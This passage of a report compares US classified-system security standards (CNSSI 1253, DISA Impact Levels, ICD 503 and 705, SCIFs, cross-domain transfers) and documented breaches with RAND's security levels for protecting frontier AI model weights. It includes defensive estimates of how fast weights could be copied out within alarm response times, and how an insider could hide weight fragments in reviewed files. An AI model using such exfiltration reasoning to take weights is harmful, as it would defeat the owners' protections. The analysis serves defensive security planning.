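### A baseline that assumes intruders

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the starting controls for national security systems, whether or not they hold classified information. Its instruction *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually called CNSSI 1253, adds controls to NIST's baselines.

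CNSS keeps the three ratings separate, whereas NIST applies the highest one to everything. The weights server from the FISMA example would therefore keep its low availability rating and start with low-level availability controls, which would need less tailoring.

More importantly, CNSS, unlike NIST, assumes that insider threats exist in the organizations that run national security systems (NSS), and that advanced persistent threats "are targeting NSS and may already exist within NSS". It chose its additional controls with both threats in mind.

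The CNSS baselines provide only "minimal protection" against these threats, and agencies are supposed to add more where the risk calls for it. The baselines don't cover systems that handle classified information, information that needs specialized protection by law or policy, or connections between networks of different classification. CNSS covers these with overlays, including one for connections between networks and one for classified information, so even a Secret system needs more than the baseline.

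The rules for dropping controls are a little stricter than NIST's. An agency may not remove a control because it lacks the money or means to implement it. But it may record that it will not implement the control, explain why, and add the gap to its list of weaknesses. An official can then authorize the system with the gap unresolved.

### Defense Department clouds, up to Secret

For cloud services, the Defense Department uses four Impact Levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Each Impact Level uses a FedRAMP baseline, but the levels are unrelated to NIST's low, moderate and high impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets the requirements in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). DISA wrote this guide before FedRAMP changed its labels, so it still uses the old ones, Moderate and High.

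| Level | Information | Starting controls | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some nonpublic information of low sensitivity | FedRAMP Moderate | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate plus CNSSI 1253 controls for moderate confidentiality and integrity | The department's unclassified network, other private links or the internet |
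| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus CNSSI 1253 controls for high confidentiality and integrity | The department's unclassified network or other approved links |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High, the same CNSSI 1253 controls and the classified information overlay | SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or other approved circuits |

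No Impact Level covers Top Secret, because the highest, IL6, covers information only up to Secret. DISA refers customers who need more than Secret to the intelligence agencies' cloud services.

DISA first grants the service a provisional authorization, which it describes as an acknowledgement of risk. The customer's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the risk of putting particular information on the service. DISA warns its staff to read civilian agencies' authorizations carefully, since those agencies may have accepted risks that the military should not.

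Physical separation is the largest practical difference between IL5 and IL6. All of an IL6 service's infrastructure must be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems. According to a DISA rule that the compliance site ATO Pathways reproduces, the infrastructure must also sit in a facility approved for classified processing at or above the information's classification level. Amazon Web Services says it has approval for IL2 in its ordinary US regions, for IL4 and IL5 in GovCloud, and for IL6 in a separate Secret Region.

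DISA expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. This keeps costs down and gives the government software that many other customers have tested. But a flaw that a spy finds in the commercial cloud may also exist in the Secret cloud, although the separation between the two makes it harder to reach there.

### Intelligence systems

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503), a directive from October 2024, governs systems that handle SCI. It applies to the intelligence agencies and any other body that the president or the Director of National Intelligence designates.

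ICD 503 defines an authorization as a management decision to "explicitly accept a defined level of risk". NIST's definition is nearly the same, so an authorization at TS/SCI is the same kind of decision as a civilian agency's ATO. The authorizing official weighs security against the mission, the budget, the schedule and the need to share information. ODNI tells agencies to accept only the minimum risk that the mission requires, but it doesn't name an attacker the system must withstand.

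Under the directive, an official can accept equipment or software with high or critical remaining risk, even on a system where a breach would have a high impact. The official must notify the intelligence community's chief information officer of the decision, but the notification does not stop the system from running.

The directive also lets deputies accept risk, which NIST does not allow, but only when a breach would have a low or moderate impact. For frontier weights, the senior official would have to accept the risk personally. The person who assesses a system may not also authorize it. Each approval covers one "security fabric", so software approved for a Secret network needs another approval before it runs on a Top Secret one.

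ODNI also wants agencies to accept each other's security assessments without repeating the tests, unless the accepting agency's own official thinks more tests are necessary. Intelligence agencies must accept authorization decisions by Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for those countries' own systems that hold US intelligence. This saves time, but according to the directive, a risk that one agency accepts in such a connected environment is in effect a risk for all of them.

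### Inside a SCIF

ODNI's directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705) requires uniform physical and technical security for every SCIF in the intelligence community. Two other documents give the details.

ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires walls, floor and ceiling to be solid, permanent and attached to each other, and built so that a break-in leaves visible damage. US companies normally do the construction, using US citizens or permanent residents. An automated entry system needs at least two methods of identification, such as a badge and a PIN, and an alarm system must detect unauthorized entry.

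The second is ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, which specifies even the thickness of the doors (1¾ inches). It prohibits windows that open and requires alarms on those within 18 feet of the ground. Air vents larger than 96 square inches generally need bars or grilles.

The specifications also set how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. If staff lock all the SCI in approved safes when they leave, guards have 15 minutes. If material stays out, which ODNI calls open storage, guards have five minutes, or 15 if the SCIF has "security in depth". Racks of servers that run a model all night would almost certainly count as open storage.

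These times suit paper documents better than model weights. Over an uncapped 10-gigabit connection, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in fifteen minutes. In five minutes, they could copy 375 gigabytes, which is several times the size of a compressed copy. Encryption and login controls would have to fail first, but an owner of weights would still want the shorter time.

"Security in depth" means that the SCIF has at least one outer barrier, such as a fenced compound or a building with its own access controls, which makes it more likely that somebody notices an intruder early. Inside the United States, officials may then allow lighter construction as well as the slower response. RAND adds independent layers so that one can fail safely, whereas this rule lets an agency relax one layer because it has another. Outside the country, security in depth is mandatory.

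SCIFs are best known for shielding against TEMPEST attacks on equipment's stray signals, but accreditation doesn't always require shielding. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends measures if the location and equipment call for them. A SCIF deep inside a military base may need no metal shielding, while one that shares a wall with a foreign company may need a lot. Either can be accredited, so anyone concerned about this threat has to ask what the specialist recommended. A guest article for the Security Industry Association therefore overstates the protection the standards guarantee when it describes a finished SCIF as a "Faraday cage" that is "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques".

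### What separates a classified network from an unclassified one

SIPRNet and the Top Secret networks run separately from the internet, so an outsider can't send a malicious email directly to their users. An attacker needs an insider, compromised equipment, or one of the few approved routes between networks.

When data on a classified network travels between buildings, the agency has to encrypt it with equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) has approved for the purpose. For unclassified data, a product that has passed the federal tests is enough. The rules for handling the equipment also differ. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an index by a Defense Department information centre, lists separate national policies on access to classified cryptographic information, on controlled cryptographic items, and on reporting incidents that involve them.

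The NSA also approves some designs that use two layers of commercial encryption. Citing an NSA "Rule of Two", *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force, proposes that AI companies put two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the data.

Everyone who uses a classified network needs a clearance. The government investigates a person's background, including finances and foreign contacts, and decides whether to trust them with information up to a certain level. FISMA High also requires screening, but mostly lets the agency decide how thorough it is. Private companies can't issue clearances. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting as the closest companies could get, but leave open whether this would be good enough without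 government help.

Agencies also monitor what cleared users do, because investigators can miss people who pose a risk and people can change after they are cleared. Executive Order 13587, from 2011, required agencies with classified networks to set up insider threat programmes. A 2012 White House memorandum required them to monitor and audit user activity on those networks, and another in 2014 addressed risks from privileged users such as system administrators.

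ODNI's insider threat overlays include session audit (AU-14), the ability to record what a user does during a session, which none of NIST's baselines selects. They also address two-person approval, and they require every system they cover, even one rated low, to send its logs to a separate physical machine. NIST requires this only at High. Staff in the insider threat programme can combine the logs with door records, travel, reports of foreign contacts, financial disclosures and polygraph results. An employee who copies an unusual number of files might have a good reason, but the staff have grounds to investigate if the same employee has also hidden a foreign trip and come in at night.

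### One file, up and back

Agencies rarely keep a classified network completely cut off, because people need to bring in software, data and messages. A cross-domain device connects two networks of different classification and controls which files can pass between them.

Suppose an institute runs a model on a TS/SCI network. An analyst writes a file of test questions on an ordinary office computer, wants to run them on the model, and later wants the same file back with the scores filled in. Practice differs between agencies, but the trip to the TS/SCI network would look roughly like this:

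1. **Approval of the link.** Officials have already approved the systems at both ends and the connection between them. Under ICD 503, this may require a written agreement on how to secure it.
2. **Request and virus scan.** An authorized person asks for the transfer, and software on the unclassified side scans the file for malicious code.
3. **Type and content filters.** The device checks that the file really is a spreadsheet (AC-4(12) in NIST's catalogue) and that its contents follow the rules for the link (AC-4(8)). It may also rebuild the file to strip out anything hidden (AC-4(25)).
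4. **One-way transfer.** Hardware that can't carry data in the other direction passes the file up (AC-4(7)).
5. **Encryption.** If the servers are in another building, NSA-approved equipment encrypts the file for the journey.
6. **Entry and login.** The analyst leaves any phone outside, enters the SCIF, and logs in to a computer on the TS/SCI network. The system records who opens the file.

The main danger on the way up is malicious code. On the way back it is a leak, so people have to do more of the checking:

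7. **Classification review.** The analyst treats the file as TS/SCI until somebody qualified confirms that it contains nothing classified. The questions were harmless, but the scores might reveal what the model can do.
8. **Search for stray material.** Software looks for classification markings, code names, deleted text and other content that may not leave (AC-4(15)).
9. **Human approval.** A reviewer reads the file before it leaves (AC-4(9)), and a second person may have to agree (AC-3(2)).
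10. **Transfer and logging.** The device filters the file again and sends it down through a separate path. Insider threat staff can later compare the transfer with the analyst's other activity.

If classified material gets through anyway, the agency has a "spill". Staff must find and clean every machine that the file reached.

CNSS's cross-domain overlay and the officials who approve the link determine which of these checks are required. An institute without a suitable device might have a trained employee scan the file and carry it across on a disc. Files coming back would go through the same reviews.

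These checks work best on things people can read. A reviewer can see whether a page of scores mentions a secret programme, but can't tell whether the last few digits of each score are really pieces of a model's weights. A dishonest analyst could send weights out this way, but if each file hid 2 megabytes and the analyst sent ten files a day, a 100-gigabyte compressed copy would take 50,000 files and nearly 14 years. Human review therefore limits the flow of data, even though ICD 503 doesn't cap how much may leave. An automatic link that passes thousands of files a day would remove most of this protection.

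### Who approves, and who comes back to check

| What needs approval | Who grants it | What prompts another look |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department cloud service, IL4 to IL6 | DISA, and then each customer's authorizing official | Monitoring; DISA can revoke its approval if the provider stops meeting the requirements |
| Intelligence system | The authorizing official of the agency responsible for it | Continuous monitoring; ICD 503 sets no interval for a full reassessment |
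| SCIF | The accrediting official of the sponsoring agency | Periodic re-evaluation, major changes, or an expiry date if the accreditation has one |
| Contractor's classified system | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Expiry of the authorization; extra inspections if the system connects to SIPRNet |

A SCIF's accreditation is more definite than an ATO because an accredited SCIF meets a known standard, apart from any waivers. According to ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), the accreditation letter states that the agency has designed, built, inspected and certified the facility under ICD 705, and lists any waivers.

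The same document called for "regular, periodic" re-evaluations and left the sponsoring agency to decide how often, based on the sensitivity of the work, the threat, changes to the building and past performance. ODNI revised the standard in March 2022, and accreditations now carry an expiry date "when applicable", according to *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, by Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs.

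Two SCIFs can have valid accreditation under different standards. In 2010 ODNI let existing facilities continue under the rules that applied at their last accreditation. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told all of them to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association article. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors, complained that the updated requirements were unclear and that companies faced significant costs for SCIFs that already had approval.

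The government then withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on May 4, 2026, leaving no uniform deadline, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield. The current technical specifications, version 1.5.1, still apply, and officials have promised a revision that may apply to existing SCIFs. Until then, some older SCIFs will probably keep operating below the current standard.

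An AI company that held classified weights on its own premises would be a contractor under the National Industrial Security Program. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a federal rule on how contractors protect classified information took effect in February 2021, and DCSA uses NIST's framework to approve their computer systems. The company would prepare a security plan, and DCSA would assess the system and decide whether to authorize it. Under DCSA's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2018), contractors had to apply for renewal 90 days before an authorization expired and stop using the system if it lapsed. Contractors whose systems connect to SIPRNet also face cyber inspections by DCSA and the Defense Department, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*.

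DCSA recently replaced its *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) with a new guide. At a public meeting in March 2026, recorded by NISPPAC (2026), the programme's advisory committee, one speaker insisted that DCSA's regional staff treat it as a guide and not as a new set of requirements. Contractors evidently worry that different offices will give them different answers.

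### What the Pentagon is changing

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of NIST's framework. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The Department of War said that the old process relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and left systems vulnerable to sophisticated adversaries. Under the new process, automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and the system stays authorized as long as the monitoring supports it. *What’s next for the DoW’s New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct?* (2026), published in February 2026 by the defense contractor SealingTech, described a transition still under way.

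The new process changes how officials gather evidence and how quickly they act on it. The announcement did not change CNSSI 1253, the SCIF standards or clearances. The monitoring should catch mistakes sooner, but it has the same limits as FedRAMP's automated checks. The plan to base tests on real threats could matter more for protecting weights, because testers who copy a foreign intelligence service's methods might find attack routes that no checklist includes.

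According to the National Law Review, the presidential memorandum NSPM-12 requires inventories of national security systems across the government and will bring new CNSS directives and thresholds for reporting incidents. The NSA can also order any agency to take immediate action on such a system, so a civilian institute with classified weights could receive direct orders from the NSA in an emergency.

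### What is not public

The standards for walls, doors and alarms are public, but the threat information behind many decisions is not. The State Department's list of technical threats abroad and the NSA list that TEMPEST specialists consult are classified. Even information linking a threat level to a particular SCIF's location is normally classified. ICD 503 leaves much of the technical detail to standards from the intelligence community's chief information officer, and ODNI does not publish all of those standards.

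Outsiders also can't look up the security details of a particular facility. Agencies record accreditations and waivers in an internal database, and they don't publish penetration test results or the settings of their cross-domain devices. A spy could use a list of waivers to choose where to start. Because of this secrecy, an outsider who hears that a network has TS/SCI accreditation can't tell whether its SCIF has shielding, which year's standards it meets, or what risks an official accepted. Classified networks may be stronger than the public documents suggest because some rules are unpublished, though waivers may make a particular network weaker.

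## How authorized and accredited systems have fared against real attackers

Agencies keep the details of their accreditations secret, but auditors, official testers and courts have published much about how government systems fail. A failure is evidence about a tier only if the system's tier at the time is clear. It is unclear for most of the best-known breaches of unclassified systems, so the best evidence about FISMA High comes from audits.

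### Audits of high-impact systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has studied systems known to be rated high-impact. GAO's *Agencies Need to Improve Controls over Selected High-Impact Systems* (2016) covers 24 major agencies, which reported 912 high-impact systems, about 9 percent of all their systems. Eighteen of the agencies had at least one.

GAO asked those 18 agencies to name the three kinds of attacker they considered most serious. All 18 named nations and 12 named malicious insiders, according to a survey chart in the trade magazine FCW (2016). The agencies running High systems were therefore most worried about attackers that NIST says its baselines do not address.

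In fiscal 2014, 11 of the agencies reported 2,267 security incidents on their high-impact systems, and one agency accounted for 61 percent of them. Almost 500 incidents involved malicious code and 202 involved unauthorized access, according to Nextgov's *High-impact federal systems are vulnerable and under constant assault* (2016). These totals are hard to interpret because an incident may not involve theft, and agencies with better monitoring will report more incidents.

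GAO also tested two systems at each of four agencies: NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Department of Veterans Affairs. All eight systems had a high rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Area | Systems with at least one weakness, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Protecting the system's boundary | 8 |
| Limiting what each user may do | 8 |
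| Identifying users | 7 |
| Logging and monitoring | 7 |
| Encryption | 3 |

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Administrators shared accounts on servers supporting five of the eight systems, so logs could not show which administrator had taken an action. Five systems did not record all important security events. The agencies' own deadlines for installing critical updates ranged from 7 to 30 days, but one system lacked 34 critical updates on the seven machines GAO tested, including one from April 2011.

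GAO also found that none of the four agencies fully met its criteria for assessing controls or planning repairs. An authorizing official could therefore have accepted a risk without knowing how large it was. OPM, which had recently suffered one of the worst breaches in the government's history, disagreed with GAO's recommendation on evaluating its control assessments.

All eight systems that GAO tested fell short in controls that the High baseline already required. A system missing years-old critical updates would not meet even SL2, which a fully implemented High baseline roughly supports. However, the sample was small and not random, the tests are a decade old, and a weakness does not show that an attacker got in.

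Later government-wide reviews are less useful for judging a tier. GAO's *Weaknesses Continue to Indicate Need for Effective Implementation of Policies and Practices* (2017) reported that in fiscal 2016 most of the 24 agencies had weaknesses in all five control areas that GAO tracks. Inspectors general also rate each agency's whole security programme every year on a five-step scale, on which the fourth step normally counts as effective. A poor rating may therefore reflect neglected low-impact systems, and a good one does not show that any particular High system is sound.

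### A red team inside a civilian agency

In 2023 CISA sent a red team against a large civilian agency without warning its network defenders. The team imitated a state's hackers for about five months, and the defenders did not detect it during that time. It then spent three months helping the agency improve.

The team got in through a web server that lacked a published security update. CISA told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to fix it, and somebody else exploited it in the meantime. On the server, the team found old backup files containing a scrambled password for a privileged account and quickly cracked the password using a list of common words.

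This gave the team control of one part of the network, but the team could not cross into the part that ran on Windows. It got into that part by sending an employee a malicious email. It then found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. The agency had not changed two of these passwords in more than eight years. The team used them to take over the entire Windows network and then reached systems at another federal organization.

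CISA did not publish the impact level of the systems involved, so the exercise is an imperfect test of FISMA High. But the team reached several high-value assets and found no noticeable extra protection on any of the servers it accessed, so designating a system as high-value had evidently not been enough to get it isolated.

A fault in one of the red team's tools also sent out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's security products did not flag it. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's suggested SL4 cap would allow that much data out in about two months. At the afternoon's rate, a thief could remove a 100-gigabyte compressed copy in 13 afternoons.

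The team was meant to simulate a sophisticated state attacker, but little of what CISA describes required a state's resources. The ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class could also exploit a known flaw, a weak password and a forgotten file, and send a deceptive email. Some defenses helped. The separation between the two halves of the network held until the team obtained passwords from elsewhere, and the agency's identity management software blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials.

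### Breaches of unclassified systems

In the 2015 OPM breach, intruders whom US officials linked to China took the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and background investigation files on 21.5 million. Those files list debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which would help an intelligence service decide whom to recruit. The breach may be better evidence of a lapsed authorization process than of a failure at the High tier. The size of the loss does not establish how OPM had rated the systems beforehand, and OPM's inspector general had warned in 2014 that 11 of the agency's systems were running without a valid authorization.

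Two recent breaches don't count for or against FISMA High because the impact levels of the affected systems are unclear. In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state-backed hackers had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote support software, and used it to reach employees' workstations and unclassified documents. In July 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, exploited flaws in SharePoint servers that organizations ran themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration was among the reported victims. The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's Exchange Online is also inconclusive because the FedRAMP tier of the stolen mail is uncertain.

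The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a group linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to confirm that a user had logged in. A signing key resembles model weights in that it is valuable, has to stay in use, and remains in place after a thief copies it.

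The attackers could use the key to forge proof that they were legitimate users. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the attackers use it to open government mailboxes too. They entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, including those of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

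Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not. It also failed to notice the theft. The State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, using an alert it had built from a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a paid premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the attackers got the key, but nine months later it still did not know, and it had no logs showing the key being taken.

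The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and noted that other large cloud companies had defenses that Microsoft lacked. Its recommendations included storing keys in isolated systems, where feasible in dedicated hardware security modules, the kind of device on which RAND based its SL5 proposal. It also recommended that providers keep access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. An AI developer that kept its logs for only 30 days could end up in Microsoft's position, knowing that someone had a copy of its weights but not how they got it or whether they could still get in the same way.

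The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer at a company Microsoft had acquired. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has produced no specific evidence. In a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early 2024, Russia's foreign intelligence service reached some of the company's source code. Both intrusions reached Microsoft's corporate systems, which a certificate for a government cloud does not have to cover.

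In one recent case, the systems' authorization tier is clear, but no theft is known to have occurred. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department clouds at IL4 and IL5. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice for the department within days. ProPublica later reported that the security plan Microsoft had given the department described escorted access without mentioning China. An official who read that plan could not have properly weighed the risk of using engineers there.

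### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, has red teams attack military commands during exercises. In fiscal 2023 it assessed nine combatant commands and four services. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports that perimeter defenses were effective at most of them, but that red teams that got past the perimeter generally succeeded. DOT&E considered a persistent adversary highly likely to get through any perimeter, given enough time. A year earlier, it had written that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Defense Department's networks.

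The published findings do not separate classified networks from unclassified ones, and the detailed reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a red team that "generally succeeded" did so on SIPRNet or on an office network connected to the internet. According to the same findings, several commands had improved since earlier years, and some sections of the network had become well defended after repeated testing and repair.

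These red teams were probably weaker than the attackers that matter most for frontier weights. Their exercises and tests usually last one or two weeks, although DOT&E has been giving some teams longer. RAND's OC4 operation, by comparison, lasts a year. In 2023 the Pentagon's teams were short of staff and had lost many of their most experienced members. DOT&E has also said that they lacked the resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by a near-equal power. A leading state could therefore very likely break into any system that such a team can, and might also get into systems that the team cannot.

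In 2023, DOT&E reported that the Defense Department had been unable to independently test the commercial clouds that held its classified data because it had limited access to the providers' infrastructure. The department's newer cloud contracts and recent legislation require such tests. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that the department was moving office software for its Secret network to a commercial cloud and that a military test command was supporting the cyber testing. DOT&E also reviewed the department's cross-domain devices, decided they needed further evaluation, and placed them under its formal oversight.

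The latest results mostly cover weapons and other large programmes rather than networks. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged six of the 12 programmes it assessed in fiscal 2025 survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The shortfalls were mainly cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it judged 30 percent survivable. These results are weak evidence about a server that holds model weights, but they show that Defense Department approval processes regularly leave serious flaws for later testers to find.

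### How secrets have left classified networks

For classified networks the level is usually easier to establish, because court cases and official inquiries describe where the material came from.

| Case | Network | Who did it | What failed | What left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of military networks, 2008 | Secret and Top Secret, according to press reports | A foreign intelligence agency | Control of removable drives | Not established |
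| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Secret (SIPRNet) | An Army intelligence analyst | Control of discs; detection of bulk copying | More than 700,000 documents |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Top Secret (NSA) | A contractor working as an administrator | Checks on what administrators copied | About 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's count |
| Harold Martin, arrested 2016 | Top Secret (NSA and other agencies) | A contractor | Detection of material leaving the building | Part of 50 terabytes found in his possession |
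| Joshua Schulte, 2016 | Classified CIA network; exact level not clear | A CIA programmer | User monitoring, shared passwords, control of removable media | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes |
| NSA hacking tools, published from 2016 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Software for breaking into computers |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Top Secret, including SCI | An Air National Guard technician | Supervision and control of printing | Hundreds of documents |

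Only the 2008 case is clearly an outside intrusion. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the code spread undetected to classified and unclassified networks. Lynn wrote that the code could have sent data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that it had taken any particular file. Separation from the internet did not keep a foreign intelligence service's software out of the classified networks, though sending secrets back across that gap is harder.

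The hacking tools fit neither category. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA software in 2016, and other attackers used some of it in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world. The public still doesn't know whether the group had a source inside the agency, broke into a network, or found the tools on a computer that NSA hackers had used for an operation. Without knowing which system the tools came from, nobody can treat the loss as a failure of a particular level of accreditation.

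In the other five cases, a person with a clearance removed the material. More recent cases follow the same pattern. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty in January 2025 after leaking Top Secret documents about Israeli plans to strike Iran. In May 2025 the Justice Department charged Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. Prosecutors said he copied the secrets by hand onto a notepad and carried the pages out.

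In publicly known cases, insiders have taken data out of classified networks far more often than outside attackers have. Outsiders can also steal what insiders remove. Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, took classified files home for years, and newspapers reported that Russian hackers obtained them from his home computer.

Model weights are too large to steal through handwritten notes, or through printouts and photographs like Teixeira's. But Manning, Snowden and Schulte copied digital files in bulk, and at least some of these thefts were large enough to worry the owner of a frontier model. Even the CIA's lowest estimate of what Schulte took, 180 gigabytes, is larger than a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model. Investigators found 50 terabytes of data in Martin's possession. He had accumulated it over many years and much of it was not classified, but the total shows that guards and bag checks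 do not reliably stop people from carrying out large amounts of data.

The insider threat rules of 2011 and 2012 followed Manning's leak, but Snowden took his documents soon afterwards. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that NSA still had not finished the reforms it had promised, including two-person access to data centers. That same year, the CIA network that Schulte copied had no user monitoring, four years after the White House required it. An internal CIA task force, whose report Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, also found that users shared administrators' passwords and that the network had no effective control over removable media.

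On RAND's scale, each of these people is an OC3 attacker. Their cases show that one person acting alone can take a great deal of data from a classified network, but not that such networks usually fail against insiders. More than a million people hold Top Secret clearances, and very few are known to have taken large collections of material. An institute would give far fewer people access to its weights, but a foreign intelligence service that wanted the model could concentrate on recruiting them.

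### What known breaches cannot show

The imbalance between insider and outsider cases partly reflects how cases come to light. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all gave material to people who published or shared it. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret, because a government that discovers it can change its plans and close the route used to steal the material. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The agency's task force acknowledged that the CIA might never have noticed if he had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

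The number of known thefts depends on three quantities:

known thefts = attempts × chance of success × chance that the public finds out

The number of publicly known break-ins does not, on its own, show how secure a classified network is. Suppose foreign services have made 100 serious attempts to break into a network, and the public knows of one success. The network may have stopped the other 99 attempts, or it may have stopped only 50 and had 49 more break-ins that never became public. The actual number of attempts is also secret, and even the defenders do not know it.

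The absence of reported breaches is therefore poor evidence that a system is secure. Outsiders also cannot measure success by counting the secrets that agencies have kept. There may be thousands of classified projects that no adversary has penetrated, but agencies cannot list them without revealing them, and can only say that they have found no sign of theft. Some of those projects may also have stayed secure because no leading state tried hard to steal from them.

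Known failures are more informative because when investigators can name the missing control, as they could for Schulte, the owner of a similar system can check for the same gap. Skilled outsiders tend to leave fewer traces, so investigators can say less about their intrusions. The Exchange Online case shows that even a long and expensive inquiry may not find how the attackers got in.

No case here is clearly an OC5 operation. Governments do not publish the staffing or budgets of their spying operations, so outsiders can seldom tell which class an attack belongs to. The Exchange Online intrusion was at least the work of a capable state group, and the FBI and CISA considered it highly sophisticated, but it could have been an ordinary operation (OC4) with an unusually good result. Slightly more evidence is available for the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated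 that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. That would match RAND's figure for OC5, but it was one executive's inference from the code, and the only government networks known to have been compromised were unclassified.

The public record contains no confirmed case of an OC5 operation against a Top Secret network, successful or not. Attackers would have tried hardest to hide any operation that succeeded, and defenders would probably also have kept any failed attempt secret.

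## Whether Top Secret accreditation amounts to Security Level 5

No public evidence shows how well a Top Secret network would withstand an OC5 operation, so any judgment has to come from comparing the requirements for TS/SCI accreditation and SL5. SL5 has more in common with TS/SCI than with FISMA High or FedRAMP High, and there is a reasonable case for treating SL5 and TS/SCI as equivalent.

### The case for equivalence

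RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to TS/SCI on any system that contains the weights or has access to them. No lower level has this requirement, and SL5 is the highest level, so a reader might well conclude that a network accredited for TS/SCI already meets SL5.

CNSS also had foreign spies in mind when it wrote the rules for classified networks. It often gives "Insider Threat" or "APT" (advanced persistent threat) as its reason for adding a control to NIST's baselines. It cites APTs when it requires defense in depth at every impact level, an enhancement that NIST leaves out of all its baselines. It also tells agencies to get the safeguards in different layers from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's products doesn't undermine every layer.

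Both points are correct, but they don't show that Top Secret accreditation amounts to SL5. TS/SCI protection is one of 17 measures that RAND adds at SL5, and the benchmark also includes everything from SL1 to SL4.

RAND says that SL5 does not require government accreditation, so a company could meet this part of the benchmark by building to the SCIF specifications and consulting the relevant agencies about the rest.

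RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, although TS/SCI networks had existed for decades. If accreditation were enough for SL5, much of the intelligence community would already have reached it. This argument applies more to weights in use than to weights in storage. Weights on an encrypted drive in a locked SCIF might be very hard to steal, but the model cannot run while they are stored that way. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

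The intentions behind the rules also don't show that accreditation amounts to SL5. Many TS/SCI systems are used for ordinary office work, and a foreign state can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so rules that suit a typical TS/SCI system may be too weak for one of the few targets that a rival government wants most. CNSS requires independent penetration tests for high-impact systems, including tests of the building. Its baselines leave out red team exercises, which FedRAMP requires at High.

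### What else SL5 requires

The table below compares some of RAND's SL5 measures with what an outsider can infer from TS/SCI accreditation. Individual networks may do better.

| SL5 measure | What TS/SCI accreditation implies |
|---|---|
| Eight independent security layers | Defense in depth, with no set number of layers |
| Formal verification of critical hardware | Not a general requirement |
| Software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources | Supply chain checks, but an official may accept equipment with high remaining risk |
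| A completely isolated network with a monthly limit on outgoing data | Separation from the internet, with approved links to other networks and no set limit |
| Nobody interacts with the system alone | Depends on the agency |
| Frequent inspection of every device, perhaps weekly | No general interval for inspecting each device |
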